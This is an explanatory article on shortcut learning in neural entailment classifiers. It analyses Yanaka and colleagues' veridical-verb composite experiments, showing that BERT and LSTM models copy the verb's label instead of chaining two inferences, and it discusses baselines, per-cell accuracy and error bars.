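# Similarity-based shortcuts in neural entailment classifiers

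## Entailment classification and inferences built from two steps

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", since anyone who accepts the first sentence will accept the second. This pair comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced about 570,000 labelled pairs, enough to train neural networks on the task.

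A network can learn to give the right label without learning to draw the inference, for instance by giving a new pair the label of the training pairs it most resembles. Researchers call such strategies shortcuts. The main evidence for this one comes from pairs that require two inferences in a row, which Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) constructed for *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*.

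NLI collections usually have three labels. Bowman and colleagues showed people a photo caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo ("There are animals outdoors"), one that might be true ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick") and one that was definitely false ("The pets are sitting on a couch"). These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples. Many experiments merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment. Yanaka and colleagues do this, and their tables abbreviate entailment to "yes" and non-entailment to "unk".

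Entailment classification uses a looser standard than formal logic. In formal logic, a conclusion follows from the form of the sentences alone, whereas "a boy plays" entails "a kid plays" only because of what "boy" and "kid" mean. The labels also usually record what ordinary readers would conclude, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls "entailment by democracy".

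### How a neural classifier arrives at a label

A typical starting point is BERT, a language model that learns from large amounts of unlabelled text before being trained on a particular task. Devlin and colleagues, who introduced it in *BERT* (2018), feed in the premise and hypothesis as one string, with a special marker at the front and another between the sentences. The network turns each word and marker into a vector (a long list of numbers) and, at each layer, recalculates every vector from all the others, so the words of the premise and hypothesis affect each other's vectors. After the last layer, the vector at the front marker represents the whole pair.

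Jurafsky and Martin describe the remaining steps in their textbook chapter *Masked Language Models* (2026). A final layer multiplies that vector by a table of weights to produce a score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, if the scores are 2 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment, *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*⁰ is 1, so the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

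For each labelled pair, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. In the example just given, the loss is about 0.13 if the correct label is entailment and about 2.13 if it is non-entailment. The program then adjusts the weights of the final layer, and usually those of BERT, slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process with more pairs.

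The loss depends only on the label probabilities, so two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on the training pairs have the same loss, even if one amounts to a rule of inference and the other to a lookup of familiar phrases.

### Two basic inferences and their composite

If Jo knows that Ann and Bob left, then Ann and Bob left. "Know" is a veridical verb, meaning that it implies that the clause after it is true. "Hope" is non-veridical, because Jo can hope that Ann and Bob left even if they didn't.

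Yanaka and colleagues build their pairs from two kinds of basic inference. A verb inference goes from "Someone VERB that S" to the bare clause S, as in "Jo knows that Ann and Bob left" to "Ann and Bob left". An embedded inference has no such verb and goes from S to another sentence S′, as in "Ann and Bob left" to "Bob left". A composite inference combines the two by going directly from the first premise to the final conclusion, as in "Jo knows that Ann and Bob left" to "Bob left". In this example, both basic inferences are entailments, and so is the composite.

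Changing a single word breaks it. If Jo only *hopes* that Ann and Bob left, the verb inference fails. If Jo knows that Ann *or* Bob left, the verb inference is fine, but now the embedded inference fails, because it may have been Ann who left. With two labels for each basic inference there are four combinations, or cells:

| Premise (the hypothesis is always "Bob left") | Verb inference | Embedded inference | Composite |
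|---|---|---|---|
| Jo knows that Ann and Bob left | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| Jo knows that Ann or Bob left | entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment |
| Jo hopes that Ann and Bob left | non-entailment | entailment | non-entailment |
| Jo hopes that Ann or Bob left | non-entailment | non-entailment | non-entailment |

The composite label is the logical AND of the two basic labels, as Fu and Frank (2023) spell out in *SETI*, a later benchmark with the same construction. If entailment is 1 and non-entailment is 0, the composite label is their product.

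AND is awkward to test because the embedded inference doesn't matter when the verb is non-veridical. As Fu and Frank point out, a model could therefore get both "hopes" rows right by answering non-entailment for every such verb. Copying the label of the verb inference gives the right answer in three of the four rows. It is wrong only in the second, where the verb is veridical and the embedded inference fails.

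In the "hopes" rows, the clause isn't guaranteed to be true, but it could be. Some verbs do imply that what follows is false. Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, give the example of "refuse": if she refused to dance, she didn't dance. "Hope" doesn't imply that the clause is true or that it is false, so "Jo hopes that Ann and Bob left" and "Bob left" would be a neutral pair under the three-label scheme.

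Ross and Pavlick also argue that what people infer from these verbs in real sentences depends heavily on context, so a verb's class is only a rough guide to any one sentence. The composite rule ignores context and fixes the label by the verb. This simplification makes it possible to work out the composite label from the two basic ones.

### Transitivity and systematicity

The top row of the table is an instance of transitivity: if A entails B, and B entails C, then A entails C. Logicians know the principle as the cut rule, or in its older form as the syllogism. (With labels that record what a typical reader would conclude, even this can leak, because two steps that are each very likely may lead to a conclusion that is less so. Pairs built from "and" and "or" mostly avoid the problem.)

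The other three rows don't follow from transitivity. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, list how the labels of two linked pairs constrain the label of the third. Two entailments in a row give an entailment, and an entailment followed by a contradiction gives a contradiction. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence contradicts the last. A neutral step constrains the third label much less. "Ann left" neither entails nor contradicts "Ann and Bob left", which entails "Someone left", but "Ann left" still entails "Someone left" directly.

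The lower rows hold only because the test pairs offer no other route from premise to hypothesis. "Jo hopes that Ann and Bob left" gives information about Jo's hopes, while the hypothesis is about whether Bob left, so the two are connected only through the clause S. If either link fails, the composite inference fails. The rule would not hold for a dataset with hypotheses like "Someone hopes for something", which don't depend on S.

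Chaining inferences is one case of a more general property that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn named systematicity. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they use the word to mean that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. For example, no native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might, because you can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest.

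Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same claim about inference. You don't find people who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a version with four people, but not from a version with three. They explain this by saying that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that a single mental operation applies to every thought with the right structure. Neural networks (in 1988, "connectionist" models) have no such structure built in. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that you can design a network that draws all of these inferences. They object that you can just as easily design one that draws only some of them, which leaves unexplained why minds never turn out that way.

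Fodor and Pylyshyn doubt that similarity between relations can explain why a two-step inference is valid. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid because both steps use the same relation and that relation is transitive. If the two relations were merely similar, someone would have to say what kind of similarity guarantees the conclusion, and they knew of no account that did.

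Their argument is about the mind's internal representations, as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses. A test that looks only at output labels therefore bears on it indirectly, because a network might produce consistent labels either because its representations have the right structure or because it has memorised a great deal. The psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni argue that a suitable training method gives networks human-like systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reply, in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, that this conclusion is premature.

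One of the datasets that Yanaka and colleagues made is built from 30 verbs and 1,000 embedded inferences, which can be combined into 30,000 composites. A classifier that can chain the two steps needs only 1,030 facts to derive them all, 30 about the verbs and 1,000 about the embedded pairs, while a classifier that can't chain has to learn each composite separately. Putting the premise under a second verb ("Kim realizes that Jo knows that…") raises the number of composites to 900,000, but the chaining classifier still needs the same 1,030 facts. Each further level of embedding multiplies the total by 30, and in this sense Yanaka and colleagues say that a model without transitivity must memorise an exponential number of combinations.

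### Shortcuts, held-out combinations and chance

In practice, a network won't memorise 30,000 separate facts if a simpler pattern covers most of them. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It still does well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it can only guess when the stars and moons are moved around.

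*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is no single agreed formal definition of a shortcut. A workable definition for entailment is a decision strategy that fits the training data but isn't the inference the task's designers wanted to test. A similarity-based shortcut gives a new pair the label of the training examples it most resembles. This often works well, but it fails when two pairs look alike and have different labels. For example, "Jo knows that Bob left" entails "Bob left", but the similar-looking "Jo knows that Ann or Bob left" does not.

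An ordinary test set is poorly suited to detecting whether a model relies on resemblance. Experimenters usually split their data at random, so any regularity the network exploited in training also appears in the test. They can instead test on a held-out combination, where the network sees all the parts during training but not some way of combining them. For example, they can train it on verb inferences and embedded inferences, then test it on composites of the two. A model that has learned both parts and can chain them should do well, while one that has learned both but relies on resemblance may or may not, depending on which training pairs the new ones resemble.

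Interpreting the scores from such a test requires a baseline. Chance is the accuracy of uniform random guessing, which is 50% with two labels and 33.3% with three, however common each label is. A program that always gives the most common label can score higher. When Bowman and colleagues merged their three labels into two, always answering non-entailment was right 66% of the time, and it would be right 75% of the time on a composite test with equal numbers of pairs in the four cells. Researchers therefore report accuracy for each cell separately. All the pairs in a cell have the same correct label, so a program that always answers non-entailment gets 100% in three cells and 0% in the fourth, whereas random guessing gets about 50% in each.

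## The experiment that exposed the shortcut

By 2021, researchers knew of many constructions that cause errors in NLI models, but they had mostly tested each one on its own. Yanaka and colleagues wanted to test how two kinds of inference interact. Verbs such as "know" and "hope" are convenient for this because almost any sentence can follow "know that" or "hope that". An experimenter can put each premise from an existing collection of sentence pairs after one of these verbs and get composites with known labels. The main experiment uses these composites as the held-out combination.

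### Thirty verbs and one template

Yanaka and colleagues started with 67 verbs that appear in two earlier datasets and kept 30 of them. Fifteen are veridical: acknowledge, admit, discover, find, know, learn, note, notice, observe, realize, recognize, remember, reveal, see and understand. The other fifteen are non-veridical: argue, claim, imply, doubt, suspect, believe, think, assume, feel, hear, estimate, expect, predict, hope and wish. ("Doubt" hints that the clause is false, but with two labels all that matters is that it doesn't make the clause true.)

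Every premise has the form "Someone VERB that S". This template comes from *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* (White, Rudinger and colleagues, 2018), which collected judgements about English verbs that take a clause. For each sentence, such as "Someone knew that a particular thing happened", ten people judged whether that thing happened. The sentences contain as little as possible besides the verb, so the answers depend almost entirely on it.

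Yanaka and colleagues kept the empty subject "someone", which stops a reader from reasoning about who is speaking and how reliable they are. They couldn't keep the empty clause, because the embedded inference depends on the clause's content.

### The Boolean set and the SICK set

The embedded inferences come from two sources. For the Boolean set, Yanaka and colleagues wrote a small grammar with ten names, ten intransitive verbs, ten transitive verbs, "and", "or" and two forms of negation. A program uses the grammar to generate a premise such as "Ann and Bob saw Chris or Daniel" and translates it into a logical formula:

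(Ann saw Chris ∨ Ann saw Daniel) ∧ (Bob saw Chris ∨ Bob saw Daniel)

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The program picks one of the four simple statements at random, say "Ann saw Chris", and uses either that statement or its negation as the hypothesis. An automated theorem prover then checks whether the premise entails the hypothesis. This premise doesn't entail "Ann saw Chris", because Ann may have seen only Daniel. A premise can contain up to six logical connectives, so some are much harder to read than this one. An example from the paper is "Someone argued that it was not the case that Greg hated John or Elliot".

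The labels in the Boolean set are beyond dispute, but the sentences are artificial. Yanaka and colleagues used SICK for more natural sentences. Marelli, Menini and Baroni describe this collection of about 10,000 English sentence pairs in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*. The sentences come from image descriptions, and crowdworkers supplied the labels. Some of the inferences depend on the meaning of a word, such as inferring "A kid was playing a guitar" from "A boy was playing a guitar". Others involve a change of structure, such as from active to passive.

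| | Embedded inferences | Verb inferences | Composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean set | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| SICK set | 1,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The SICK set puts every embedded premise under all 30 verbs, while the Boolean set has only two verb inferences for each embedded inference. In both sets, half of the basic inferences are entailments, so one in four composite inferences is an entailment.

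One SICK composite has the premise "Someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device" and the hypothesis "The boy was enthusiastically playing in the mud". The basic inferences used to train a network will usually include both sentences, but not as a pair. The premise will appear with the hypothesis "A cat was playing with a device", labelled as entailment.

### Two networks, five runs each

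Yanaka and colleagues tested two kinds of network, an LSTM (long short-term memory network) and BERT-base. An LSTM is an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time, updating a running vector after each word. Theirs processes the premise and the hypothesis separately, joins the two final vectors end to end, and passes the result through three more layers and a softmax. Its only pretrained component is GloVe, a list that gives each word a vector of 300 numbers.

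The researchers trained each network for 25 passes through the data, or until it stopped improving. They held back a tenth of the basic inferences as a validation set and kept the version of each network that scored best on it. The validation set contained no composites, so this choice didn't favour networks that can chain inferences. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results.

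### Accuracy in each cell

These are the average accuracies, in percent, after training on the basic inferences alone:

| Verb inference | Embedded inference | LSTM, Boolean | BERT, Boolean | LSTM, SICK | BERT, SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | 89.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| entailment | non-entailment | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| non-entailment | entailment | 93.4 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
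| non-entailment | non-entailment | 92.1 | 99.5 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| All composites | | 70.2 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
| Validation: verb inferences | | 93.3 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 99.2 |
| Validation: embedded inferences | | 89.2 | 100.0 | 81.9 | 89.1 |

Both networks do well in three of the cells and very badly in the cell with a veridical verb and an embedded inference that fails. The correct label for these pairs is non-entailment, but on the SICK set BERT labels about 91% of them as entailment, and the LSTM labels all of them as entailment.

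Scores vary somewhat between runs. BERT's 8.9% has a standard deviation of 7.8 points, and the LSTM's 6.3% on the Boolean set has a standard deviation of 12.8 points. The LSTM's spread is roughly what you would get if four runs scored near zero and one scored about 30%. Even 30% is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Errors on the individual steps don't explain the low scores. On the SICK set, BERT correctly labels 99.2% of the validation verb inferences and 89.1% of the embedded ones. If it chained the two steps and made errors at those rates, it would wrongly answer entailment only when it judged the verb veridical and got the embedded inference wrong, which would happen about 11% of the time (0.992 × 0.109). Its accuracy in this cell would be about 89%, ten times the actual figure.

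Composites aren't especially hard to learn either, since the models fail on them only when training leaves them out. When Yanaka and colleagues trained on a random nine tenths of the composites and tested on the rest, BERT scored 100% in every cell of both sets and the LSTM scored at least 98%.

Their explanation is that the networks label a composite by its similarity to the verb inferences from training, rather than chaining the two inferences. The example about the cat and the muddy boy belongs to the failing cell. In training, every premise with "remember", including this one, appears with the label entailment, so a network that relies on similarity will answer entailment again. The two sentences in the example have almost no content in common, so any resemblance to a training pair must come mainly from the premise.

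(The overall figures in the table come from the full paper. A short summary by Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, *Do Neural Models Learn Transitivity of Veridical Inference?*, gives BERT 84.2% on the Boolean set, which is too high for the cell figures printed above it. In the full paper, 84.2% is the score of an LSTM with different training data.)

### Training on MultiNLI

Training only on templates might itself make networks behave oddly, so Yanaka and colleagues also trained both networks on MultiNLI, a large general-purpose NLI collection. An earlier result gave some reason to expect this to help. When Ross and Pavlick trained BERT on MultiNLI and then swapped the main verbs of test sentences, BERT's predictions moved towards those it usually makes for the new verb. It had therefore learned something about individual verbs without special training on them.

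BERT's accuracies with MultiNLI alone, and with MultiNLI plus the basic inferences, were as follows:

| Verb inference | Embedded inference | Boolean, MultiNLI only | Boolean, both | SICK, MultiNLI only | SICK, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | 66.3 | 100.0 | 85.9 | 100.0 |
| entailment | non-entailment | 4.9 | 60.5 | 28.4 | 22.3 |
| non-entailment | entailment | 12.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 | 100.0 |
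| non-entailment | non-entailment | 13.2 | 99.9 | 31.1 | 100.0 |
| All composites | | 24.4 | 88.3 | 39.7 | 80.6 |

Networks trained only on MultiNLI have low accuracy in all three non-entailment cells because they predict entailment for most pairs, whatever the verb (more than 80% of the Boolean test and more than 60% of the SICK test). For example, they wrongly infer "John saw Tom" from "Someone wished that John saw Tom or Greg". Yanaka and colleagues connect this to the known tendency of MultiNLI-trained models to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats a stretch of the premise.

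These scores are weak evidence about chaining, because the same networks are also poor at the separate steps they would need to chain. BERT trained on MultiNLI alone correctly classifies 68.1% of the verb inferences and 54.4% of the embedded inferences in the Boolean validation set.

The mixture is more informative because BERT again gets at least 91% on each kind of basic inference. On the SICK set, BERT repeats the earlier pattern, scoring 100% in three cells and 22.3% in the fourth. Adding the basic inferences to MultiNLI makes both networks better at the two steps, but it lowers their accuracy on the composites in the fourth cell, which need both steps. BERT drops from 28.4% to 22.3%, and the LSTM from 45.6% to 3.6%.

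On the Boolean set, the mixture raises the failing cell to about 60% for both networks. Yanaka and colleagues doubt that chaining explains the improvement. In the errors, they found that the networks tend to answer non-entailment if either sentence contains a negation, as in "Someone knew that Fred praised Henry or Ann" and "Fred did not praise Ann". In MultiNLI, negation words often go with contradiction, which counts as non-entailment here. Half of the Boolean recipe's choices for a hypothesis are negative statements, so this tendency would give the right answer for many pairs in the failing cell without any inference. SICK sentences are more varied, and the tendency helps less there.

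This is plausible but probably incomplete. "Ann and Bob did not swim" entails "Ann did not swim", so the top row should contain negations too, and a network that always answered non-entailment to negations would get those wrong. BERT gets 100% in the top row, so it must use negation more selectively than the explanation implies, or something else is also helping.

### Varied templates and flipped labels

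The networks might also have relied only on 30 verbs in a rigid frame. Yanaka and colleagues tested this with two further versions of the SICK experiment.

In one test, they replaced "Someone" with more varied openings, using forty main clauses from Ross and Pavlick's dataset, such as "At that moment, we VERB that", "Some economists VERB that" and "Hanson VERB that". BERT's accuracy in the failing cell fell from 8.9% to 2.3%, and the LSTM's stayed at zero. Both still scored about 98% or more in the other three cells, so the failure doesn't depend on the word "someone".

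In the other version, they kept the original template but flipped the labels of a random 10% of the verb inferences, so a "know" pair was sometimes labeled non-entailment. They did this to imitate real usage, where a verb's effect varies with context. BERT's accuracy in the failing cell rose to 17.9% and the LSTM's to 2.2%, while their scores elsewhere fell to between about 90% and 98%.

Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the failure persists under more natural conditions. But the flipped labels are a fairly mild test. The verb still predicts the label of a verb inference 90% of the time, so a network that relies on it makes few errors in training. The flips are also random, whereas exceptions in real text have reasons that a reader can often work out from the sentence.

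### What people answered

To find out whether people do better, Yanaka and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge 960 of the SICK composites, covering all 30 verbs. Three people rated each pair from 1 (the hypothesis is definitely not true, given the premise) to 5 (definitely true). A rating of 4 or 5 counted as entailment and anything lower as non-entailment, and the majority judgment determined each pair's label. The raters agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.76.

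| Verb inference | Embedded inference | People | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | 98.8 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| entailment | non-entailment | 98.8 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| non-entailment | entailment | 44.9 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| non-entailment | non-entailment | 99.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| All composites | | 85.5 | 77.2 | 72.9 |

People almost never make the networks' mistake, but they do poorly on the third row, where they agree with the official label less than half the time. For example, many accept that a man is jumping after reading "Someone believed that a man is jumping off a low wall".

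Yanaka and colleagues attribute this to what Ross and Pavlick call veridicality bias, a tendency to take the clause as true even when the verb leaves it open. Ross and Pavlick took about 1,500 sentences with 137 verbs from MultiNLI and asked people to rate the truth of the clause from −2 to 2, once given the original sentence and once given a negated version. Verbs like "think that" and "want to" should leave the matter open both times, but people tended to take the clause as true after the original and false after the negation. "Most visitors prefer to linger in Formentera" doesn't strictly imply that most visitors linger there, but people rated that clause 1.3 on average, and −1.3 when the sentence was negated.

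BERT trained on MultiNLI had the same bias, but more strongly. People's ratings covered the whole scale, while BERT nearly always gave one label a probability above 99% for sentences without negation. Ross and Pavlick compared BERT with people's actual answers, which already include the human bias. Even so, for sentences without negation that used the 93 verbs that should leave the clause open, BERT agreed with people only 21% of the time, compared with 62% for verbs like "know". This may partly explain why BERT trained on MultiNLI alone does so badly in the third row of the composite test. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites later work in which verbs of this kind also disrupt the entailment judgements of large language models.

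The crowdworkers also judged 960 of the simpler verb inferences, where the hypothesis just repeats the clause. The table below shows the percentage of judgments that matched the official label for some of the non-veridical verbs. The last column gives the share of people in White and colleagues' data who treated the verb as non-veridical when the clause was only "a particular thing happened".

| Verb | Verb inference | Composite | Empty clause |
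|---|---|---|---|
| think | 18 | 57 | 95 |
| believe | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| claim | 15 | 56 | 80 |
| hear | 14 | 53 | 55 |
| hope | 77 | 92 | 85 |
| wish | 77 | 92 | 70 |
| doubt | 91 | 96 | 80 |

When "think" is followed by an empty clause, 95% of people judge that it leaves the matter open. With a real clause, it leaves the matter open in only 18% of the majority verdicts. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that natural content itself brings out the bias, but some of the gap might come from the answer options. White and colleagues offered "maybe or maybe not" as an explicit choice, whereas a crowdworker who thought a real clause was probably true could choose 4, which counted as entailment.

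The composite figures look better than the verb figures mainly because they combine two rows of the earlier table. When the embedded inference fails, people answer non-entailment however they interpret the verb, so each verb's score is at least about 50%.

Averaged over all fifteen non-veridical verbs, people match the official label on 44% of the verb inferences. This is almost the same as their 44.9% on composites in the third row, so the second step doesn't seem to lower their score. They score low because of how they read the verbs, and given that reading, their answers are about what chaining the two steps would produce. The networks also scored low, but they had learned the official labels for both steps and still gave the wrong answer to the combination.

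### Adding composites to the training data

If the networks fail because they have never seen a composite, a few examples might be enough to teach them. Yanaka and colleagues added composites with one veridical verb to the basic training data, then composites with a second verb, and so on, and tested on the SICK set each time. BERT reached 100% on the entire test with composites from four verbs. The LSTM needed twelve of the fifteen. (BERT isn't unusual in this respect: Fu and Frank later saw large gains from a handful of composites in several other pretrained models.)

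Yanaka and colleagues tested whether this result meant that the networks already had both steps and only needed to see that the steps combine. They took the embedded inferences out of the training data, leaving only verb inferences and some composites. Accuracy still improved. They argue that a network trained without the embedded inferences has no second step to combine with the first, so the improvement must come from the similarity between the test composites and the training composites. They conclude that networks can memorise composite examples but don't perform the intended chain of inferences.

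The argument has a gap, because a network in this experiment could still have learned both steps and combined them. When the verb is veridical, a composite always has the same label as its embedded inference. "Someone knows that a boy plays" entails "a kid plays" exactly when "a boy plays" does. A network can therefore learn the embedded inferences from composites with "know", even when the bare versions are removed. BERT may also have learned from its general training that boys are kids.

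Yanaka and colleagues also left the verb inferences out of training. Networks trained on embedded inferences and some composites do well everywhere except in the third row, where the verb is non-veridical and the embedded inference holds. Networks trained on the embedded inferences alone do just as well. Training only on composites with veridical verbs produces the same failure in the third row.

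Which cell the networks fail in depends on the training data. Networks trained on verb inferences fail where the composite label differs from the verb's label, while networks trained without them fail where it differs from the label of the embedded inference. This fits the idea that a composite gets the label of whatever training pairs it resembles. But the networks that fail in the third row had never trained on a non-veridical verb, so nothing in their training pairs distinguished "hope" from "know". Even a network that chained inferences perfectly would fail there unless it had learned the difference elsewhere. This doesn't explain the failures in the second row, where the training data covered both steps.

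## What accuracy below chance shows, and what it does not

With two labels, a score of 0% tells you every answer the network gave, just as a score of 100% does. A score of 50% could come from coin flips, from a rule that happens to be right on half the pairs, or from averaging runs that score near 0% with runs that score near 100%.

People scored 44.9% in the third row of the composite test, which is close to chance, but they weren't guessing. Their scores for individual verbs imply that they matched the official label on about 14% of the third-row pairs with "think" and about 84% of those with "hope", if each verb's pairs divide evenly between the two non-veridical rows. The overall score is near 50% only because it averages such different figures.

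Guessing can't produce the networks' scores. The failing cell of the SICK set has 7,500 pairs. Someone flipping a fair coin would get about 3,750 of them right, with a standard deviation of 43, whereas BERT got about 670. A coin biased to land on entailment 91% of the time would match BERT in the failing cell and get 91% in the top row, but it would get only 9% in the two rows with non-veridical verbs, where BERT gets 100%. BERT's answers must therefore depend on something in the pairs.

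This reasoning assumes that the model has to pick one of the labels. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reinitialized the last layers of a small language model and retrained it 80 times on data that included some multiple-choice questions. Guessing would score 25%, but with one mixture of training data, a group of the retrained models scored near 0% because they had failed to learn the answer format, not because they consistently preferred wrong options. Yanaka and colleagues' networks can't fail this way, since their final layer always selects one of the labels.

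With three labels, a low score also does not show which wrong label the model predicted. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by planting a known shortcut in the training data and breaking it in the test data. It reports accuracy along with a "shortcut rate", the share of test examples where the prediction matches the shortcut. With two labels, accuracy alone is enough, since every wrong answer in the failing cell matches the verb's label.

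### What each strategy predicts

The table below gives the percentage accuracy each candidate strategy would get in each cell. The verb inference's label comes first in the column headings, so "yes/unk" is the failing cell. The last column assumes equal numbers of pairs in the four cells.

| Strategy | yes/yes | yes/unk | unk/yes | unk/unk | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining both steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
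| Verb only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Embedded inference only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| Always non-entailment | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Always entailment | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A fixed strategy that uses nothing except the two basic labels must give the same answer throughout a cell. There are 2⁴ = 16 such strategies, and each has its own row of 0s and 100s. (The table leaves out the odder ones, such as answering entailment only when both steps fail.)

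One simple way to match the observed scores to these rows is to take the difference in each cell and average the four. A smaller number means a closer match:

| Observed scores | Chaining | Verb only | Embedded only | Always non-entailment | Always entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SICK | 22.8 | 2.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| LSTM, SICK | 27.1 | 2.1 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| BERT trained on MultiNLI only, SICK | 60.3 | 49.5 | 42.0 | 78.3 | 21.7 |
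| BERT trained on both, Boolean | 11.7 | 16.9 | 33.1 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| People, SICK | 14.5 | 38.9 | 11.9 | 38.9 | 61.1 |

After training on the basic inferences alone, both networks are within about two points of "verb only", and nothing else is close. BERT trained only on MultiNLI is nearest to "always entailment" but only loosely matches it. The mixture on the Boolean set is nearest to chaining, but its score of 60.5% in the cell that matters is uninformative.

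People's answers are closest to "embedded inference only", with chaining a close second. The gap between "think" and "hope" shows that people don't ignore the verb. They often read non-veridical verbs as veridical, which gives nearly the same row as ignoring the verb would.

BERT scores 100% in the unk/yes cell, correctly answering non-entailment even though the embedded inference holds. This is evidence against "embedded inference only" and "always entailment". But "verb only" and "always non-entailment" also predict 100% there, so the score gives no reason to prefer chaining to "verb only". Chaining and "verb only" differ only in the yes/unk cell. The unk/unk cell is even less useful than unk/yes, since "always entailment" is the only fixed strategy in the table that fails there.

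### Why the overall score misleads

Always answering non-entailment would score 75% on the SICK composites. BERT scores 77.2% overall, and the LSTM scores only 72.9%, even though it distinguishes veridical verbs from non-veridical ones almost perfectly. A network that chained both steps but made random errors on a quarter of the pairs would also score 75%.

A common remedy for unequal labels is to average the accuracy on entailment pairs with the accuracy on non-entailment pairs. *Classification of Anti-learnable Biological and Synthetic Data* (Kowalczyk, 2007) uses this measure, on which guessing and always giving the same label both score 50%. Here it makes things worse, because although it lowers "always non-entailment" from 75% to 50%, it raises "verb only" from 75% to 83.3%. The cell that "verb only" fails now counts for a sixth of the score instead of a quarter.

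The right baseline depends on the question. It is 50% in each cell for testing whether a network is guessing, and 75% overall for testing whether it beats a constant answer. For testing whether BERT chains the steps but makes mistakes on them, the baseline is the roughly 89% it would score in the failing cell, given its accuracy on the separate steps.

Merging labels changes the score expected from guessing. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) has BERT choose among three labels, then merges two of them into non-entailment. A model that guessed evenly among the three would answer non-entailment two thirds of the time, so its expected score in the failing cell, where non-entailment is correct, would be 66.7%.

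### Counting verbs and runs

The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* pairs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For BERT in the failing cell this gives about 0.3 percentage points, which is far too small because the formula assumes that the 7,500 pairs are independent. The pairs combine each of 15 verbs with each of 500 embedded inferences, so if a network tends to answer entailment after "know", that tendency affects 500 pairs.

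*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. *GYROval* (2026), a paper about measuring cultural values in language models, gives a related formula in which grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation between scores within it. With 500 pairs per verb and a modest ρ of 0.1, the factor is about 51, so the 7,500 pairs give about as much precision as 147 independent ones. If every pair with the same verb got the same answer, they would give only as much precision as 15.

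Corrections for grouping are less reliable with so few verbs. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

The effect is large enough to appear even in a much cruder analysis that counts each verb once. All 15 verbs have the same number of pairs, and BERT averages 8.9% over the cell. Three verbs at 50% or more would raise that average to at least 10%, so at least 13 of the 15 must have scored below 50%. If each verb were equally likely to fall on either side of 50%, at least 13 would fall below it about 0.4% of the time.

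For the LSTM's score of exactly zero, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain, so a different method is needed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval, among other methods, for small samples. For zero successes in *n* independent trials, its upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), which is 0.05% if you count 7,500 pairs and 20% if you count 15 verbs. Both are well below 50%, but only the second is a sensible guide to results with other veridical verbs. Even that is optimistic, since Yanaka and colleagues chose the verbs rather than drawing them at random.

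The main experiment also has just one template, so adding more pairs to it wouldn't show whether the failure extends to other sentences. The version with forty different main clauses is better evidence on that question.

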